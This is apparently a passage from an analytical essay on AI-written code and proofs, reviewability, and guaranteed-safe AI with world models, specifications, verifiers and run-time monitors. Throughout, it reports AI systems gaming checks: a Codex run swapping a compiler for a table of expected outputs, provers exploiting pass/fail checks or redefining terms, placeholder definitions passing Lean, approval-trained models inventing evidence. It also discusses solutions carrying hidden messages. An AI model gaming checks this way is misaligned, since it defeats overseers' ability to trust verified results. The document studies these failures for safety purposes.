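If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. People still reviewed code in detail, but those reviews covered a much smaller part of it.

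Lower readability may have added to the delay. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. This fits the third step, but elapsed time includes waiting, and the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that the adjustment missed. The effect is small compared with the doubling of each reviewer's load.

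The company did not revert a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They cannot rule out slower damage, because neither measure detects unnoticed defects or code that is becoming harder to maintain.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

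In theorem proving, a less readable proof need not make review harder, because once a kernel has checked the proof, a reviewer needs to read only the statement and the definitions and assumptions behind it. Liu describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, that consists of a short note and a Lean development reportedly 17 million lines long. Reading the development at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. But the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in standard terms, so checking that Lean verified the right claim could be easy.

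The reply also works fairly well for the unit-distance result. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof with 14,831 lines, while another system's version has roughly 33,000. Both assume the same two results from earlier work, and the team behind the shorter version checked those two statements by hand against their sources. For a reviewer who trusts the kernel, the two assumptions matter far more than the difference of roughly 18,000 lines.

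The reply fails when the prover also writes long definitions. Park describes another attempt to formalize the unit-distance proof, which needed number theory that Lean's library lacked. The automated system filled the gap with placeholder structures that passed Lean's type checks but proved nothing. To notice this, someone had to look at what the structures meant. In OpenAI's August 2026 release, the statements rested on 218 new definitions, and the kernel would accept a convoluted definition as readily as a clear one. The first step of the legibility argument therefore applies to definitions as well as proofs.

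A project can avoid this by accepting only definitions from an established library, or definitions that people wrote and reviewed before the search began. That is practical for the Riemann hypothesis but much harder in newer fields, where the library may lack the basic concepts and somebody has to formalize them first.

A formal proof also does not certify the paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn the method would be relying on an argument that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful automatic translation is, in a technical sense, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will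 stop, which no algorithm can do. Such a result would rule out a method that always works, but experts can still check a particular translation.

Readers also find problems that a kernel does not check for. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten of its August results, but experts who read the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

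### Training models to explain

Developers can also reward readability directly. Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to write solutions. The larger model earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. They repeated this over several rounds, training each new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

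By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful solutions were also correct more often than the original model's, though less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers. The method worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solution writer's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the solution writer led to accurate solutions that people found hard to read.

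The method needs a reliable signal of correctness, because rewarding persuasion alone is dangerous. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, models trained for approval invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. A formal checker could provide that signal with little effort, but only if the specification has no gaps. Otherwise, an exploit counts as correct, and training would reward the model for making it look convincing.

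### AI reviewers

AI review is the easiest remedy to scale, and many software teams already use it. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said it improved the speed and quality of their reviews, but they worried about relying on it too much. Adopters did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume than non-adopters. Teams under the most pressure may be the quickest to adopt AI review, which could hide a real benefit. One company, StrongDM, has gone further and instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

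The results for mathematics are better documented. OSVerify uses one agent to propose possible errors in a proof and another to decide whether each is real. Liu reports tests on solutions to research problems, using a deliberately weak model and allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions, compared with 36% for a majority vote of 16 reviews by the same model. It still passed the other 42%, though a stronger model would probably miss fewer.

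Repeating an ordinary AI review may add little evidence that a proof is correct. Liu and two co-authors had Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra check a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in twelve separate rounds. None found an error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft, even though it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

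## What each view predicts for guaranteed-safe AI

A flaw in a formal theorem statement usually causes mathematicians some delay and embarrassment, but a similar flaw in guaranteed-safe AI could let a dangerous system act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of proposals for AI systems whose failures would be too serious to rely on testing alone. Testers can always miss something, as happened with ChatGPT, which evaluators examined for months but whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release.

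### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- The safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

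One proposed use is screening DNA before a machine synthesizes it. The AI proposes a sequence, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification sets a cautious limit on the risk of harmful use, and the verifier has to show that the sequence's risk is below that limit.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system can never violate the specification within the model. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A proof comes with a certificate that a separate program of a few hundred lines can check, so people need to understand that program but not the proof or the AI. Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs in the same way. As in mathematics, someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

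Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. For specifications, the ranking runs from having none, through hand-written conditions for narrow properties, to a complete encoding of everything people might want.

### What the proposal says about errors

The proposal does not assume perfect specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching once a system optimizes against the proxy. They conclude that a system that is good at planning may need a highly accurate specification, which is close to the strength view.

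They suggest writing conditions stricter than safety requires, using several specifications at once, and having AI systems look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimize further. The record only partly supports this last idea. Ranking candidates after they passed did favour exploits, as when Codex replaced a real compiler with a table of expected outputs. But the prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* learned to exploit a pass-or-fail check. A threshold removes the pressure to keep optimizing after a pass, but a system can still exploit the check in order to pass.

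For inaccurate world models, they recommend including the uncertainty in the model, and they give a simple formula. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so it helps to verify a policy for a short period and then verify it again.

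The formula works only if ε describes the policy the planner chose. Engineers might estimate ε from ordinary operation, but a strong planner could select an unusual policy because the model is wrong about it. The conditional bound derived earlier limits the share of certified policies that could be dangerous. If the model is dangerously wrong about one raw proposal in 1,000, and one proposal in 100 passes, that share could be as high as a tenth.

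### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to build tools for this approach. David Dalrymple led it at first, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA originally planned to give £18 million to a non-profit for machine learning, and to test a "gatekeeper" AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

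*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, 2026), describes how this plan had changed by May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By then it had committed all its money for tools, but not all of it for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

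The first results will probably concern verified software, because specifications are relatively easy to write for it. They will provide less evidence about AI systems that act in the wider world.

The revised thesis also acknowledges that as AI systems take over proving, people must place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding tools that show human auditors counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee many AI agents. It is betting on the review view, but accepts that review will take little effort only once better tools exist.

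### Matching past failures to components

Most of the failures in earlier sections have a counterpart in one of the three components.

| Failure in the record | Component | Possible failure in a guaranteed-safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that delete a feature, or theorems weakened in translation | Safety specification | A certified policy causes a kind of harm that the specification omits |
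| Controllers that make an assumption about their environment false | World model | A policy breaks an assumption, and the proof then guarantees nothing |
| Provers that exploit gaps in the checking software | Verifier | The verifier accepts a policy that violates the specification |

The world model is the loosest match. In the maze example, the model of the robot and the obstacle was accurate. The error was in the specification, which did not require the robot to do its task if the obstacle stopped moving between its own corners. A more cautious world model would leave out the assumption that the obstacle keeps moving, which would remove the exploit because the robot would have no assumption to break. But no controller could then guarantee that the robot reaches both of its corners, because the obstacle might stay in the passage forever.

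Some exploits involve more than one component. If an AI system helps write the world model, it could redefine a term that the specification uses, as the LongCat prover did. A contradiction in the world model would make every policy provably safe, although a vacuity check could catch that.

The record contains few cases of a model being wrong about the physical world, because a theorem about prime numbers, for example, does not depend on measurement. The closest cases are in the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, where some bugs came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding software. The record therefore provides the least evidence about the world model, the component that critics attack most.

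### Policies that act before anyone notices

A maintainer can withdraw a bad patch and a mathematician can restate a theorem, but a policy that runs a power grid could do its damage in seconds, before anyone has time to correct the policy.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a run-time monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. The monitor should catch many errors in the model. It would probably miss a flaw in the specification, because the model can correctly predict the results of an unintended policy. If a hospital scheduling system met its specification by neglecting patients the specification left out, the monitor would detect no mismatch. Detecting the neglect would require a measure of harm that does not depend on the specification.

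*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a powerful controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead, which keeps n small in the formula above. But someone still has to define the states from which the backup can recover, and the arrangement does not prevent harm that leaves the system in one of those states.

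A second difference from the recorded cases is that doing nothing usually satisfies a safety specification that only forbids harm, much as the empty list satisfied the incomplete sorting specification. GenProg could not pass its tests by leaving the program unchanged, because at least one test failed at the start. An idle system is usually wasteful rather than dangerous, but switching off the controller in a moving car could cause a crash.

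The revised Safeguarded AI thesis gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Such a specification allows a system to do nothing, by design. It would also allow a system to fail to prevent a disaster it could easily have stopped, and people might disagree about whether that is acceptable.

A designer can add a performance requirement to get useful work. In a reply, Ammann suggests treating the safety and performance requirements together as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the system must reach a goal while staying out of unsafe states. This rules out idleness, but fewer proposals pass, so the conditional bound on harm gets weaker.

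### Proofs about the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and cannot guarantee what happens in the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

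This is a fair account of what such proofs cover, and it fits what Fonseca and colleagues found. It is weaker as an objection to the whole approach, because Dickson takes advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues also accept upper limits on the probability of failure. Ammann's example is a guarantee of at most a 1% chance that part of a system exceeds 15°C. Such a limit is useful even if it depends on a model, provided the model is conservative enough.

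The dispute is sharper over biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on his post objects that nobody had proposed this and that the proposals had narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens.

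Ammann replies that safety requires only a sound overapproximation, not an exact prediction. Such a model includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes many impossible outcomes. For a virus, one could model whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence unless the model clearly rules this out. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

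The reply is right about prediction, but the proposed test shows how easily a specification can leave a gap. Dickson points out that a sequence could also cause harm if someone inserted it into a human cell with a gene-editing tool such as CRISPR, so a sequence that cannot enter a cell by itself would pass the test and could still be dangerous. In a comment under Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, suggests allowing only sequences that a biosafety board has already approved. That closes more gaps, but it limits the machine to sequences people have already reviewed.

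In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biology is far beyond current science because researchers do not know what much of human RNA does. In a comment under Ammann's post, he complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance.

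Ammann concedes much of this, calling the approach a poor fit for chatbots, a good one for electrical grids and supply chains, and no cure for all AI risk. But Ammann also says the approach is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of that. Ammann relies mainly on containment, which keeps such a system from dealing with people directly. This seems sensible, but it gives up much of what people want from general-purpose AI.

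### Restricting the choice of solution

If the AI can choose among many correct solutions, the one it picks could carry a hidden message or a harmful side effect. Ammann therefore proposes that the verifier also require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information.

Trying to prove that a specification allows only one output for each input would have caught some of the failures in the record. The proof would have failed for "the output is in order", which allows many outputs for the same input. If the output must also be a permutation of the input, a list of whole numbers has only one correct output. But a specification can allow only one output and still fail to require the intended work. In the KernelBench task whose correct output was always zero, a kernel could produce that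 output without doing that work.

Most practical problems have more than one solution. There are usually many safe ways to run a grid, for example. Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice among them can carry. A limit of ten bits would let the AI choose among 1,024 equally likely solutions. Like a quantilizer, this restricts how selective the search can be, so the strength view predicts it should help.

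### Functional correctness and subversion

Advocates of formal methods also argue that a proof can block attacks that nobody anticipated. Suppose the developers of an internet service that adds positive numbers prove only that its output is always positive. This specification is too weak to ensure correct sums. But without mentioning code injection, the proof rules out every attack that would let someone run arbitrary code on the service, because such an attacker could make the service return zero.

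The argument is sound if the proof models the machine in enough detail to include the route of attack. The revised Safeguarded AI thesis also cites some practical evidence for it from HACMS, a US military research programme that put verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. They withstood sustained attacks by hired testers.

However, the argument covers only attackers who gain complete control. An attacker who could only change each sum to a different positive number would not violate the weak specification. A search procedure asked to write the service would have the same freedom, and could produce one that always returns 7. Full functional correctness, which fixes the right output for every input, removes this freedom. It leaves only effects that the specification does not mention, such as secrets leaked through the program's running time.

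For software, an existing program can sometimes supply such a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose translating old code from C into the safer language Rust, with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. If "equivalent" ignores inputs for which C leaves the behaviour undefined, the translator could drop the same overflow checks that gcc deletes. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the new code to be free of specified classes of vulnerability, but this covers only the cases that somebody thought to specify. A translation proved equivalent would also keep the old code's ordinary bugs.

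Nobody can write a comparable specification for running a supply chain, because many policies are acceptable and the designer wants the planner to choose among them. The argument from functional correctness therefore supports ARIA's shift towards cybersecurity much better than it supports gatekeepers for open-ended systems.

### Testing the predictions

The two views lead to different predictions that researchers could test in simulation. Suppose engineers write a world model and a safety specification for a power grid, then run increasingly strong planners against them. The verifier certifies some of the resulting policies, and grid experts use a more detailed simulator to decide which of the certified policies are unintended.

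| Question | Strength view | Review view |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the planner gets stronger and the specification stays fixed? | A larger share of certified policies is unintended | The share may rise, but early trials reveal most of the flaws |
| Do limits on search help? | Yes, they lower the share | Not much, and they make the system less useful |
| What happens as engineers revise the specification? | Each stronger planner exposes new flaws | New flaws become rarer until the specification is stable |
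| What would count against the view? | The share stays flat or falls as planners get much stronger | A stronger planner soon finds a harmful policy under a specification that had seemed stable |

"Limits on search" has to mean limits on which policies the planner can propose or how strongly it can favour one of them. If attempts are independent and the search stops at the first certified policy, allowing fewer attempts at a task would not change the share of certified policies that are unintended.

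Testing several revisions of a specification with the same planner would not show which view is right. Suppose a specification has ten flaws and the planner can find only six. Once engineers fix those six, no new flaws appear and the specification looks stable, which is consistent with both views. A more informative test would use a stronger planner that the engineers had kept out of the trials. If it quickly finds two of the remaining four flaws, the specification looked stable only because the first planner was too weak to find them. If several much stronger planners find nothing, that supports the review view.

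Idle policies could make the results seem to confirm the strength view when the stronger planner only acts more often. Imagine that a weak planner produces 100 certified policies, of which 90 do nothing, 9 are useful and 1 is harmful. A stronger planner also produces 100, of which 10 do nothing, 81 are useful and 9 are harmful. The harmful share of all policies rises from 1% to 9%, but the harmful share of active policies is 10% for both planners. Researchers should report both figures, since people exposed to the system also care about the total harm.

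A flat or falling share would count against the strength view only if the experts could recognize the exploits. The engineers could test this by planting flaws of varying subtlety and checking which ones the experts find.

Early trials also have a statistical limit. If experts examine 300 independently produced certified policies and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such policies are harmful. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 policies, each judged correctly. That might be feasible for software that reviewers can check quickly, but it is unlikely to be for policies that each take a specialist a day to understand. For catastrophic failures even one in 10,000 may be too many, so trials alone cannot establish that a specification is good enough.

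ARIA's work on cybersecurity could provide an early version of this test. Researchers could freeze the specification of a verified component and ask successive AI models to write versions that can be certified against it but that users would reject. They would need to record how much computation each model used, how long reviewers took to spot each bad version, and whether models released after the specification was last revised still found new ones.
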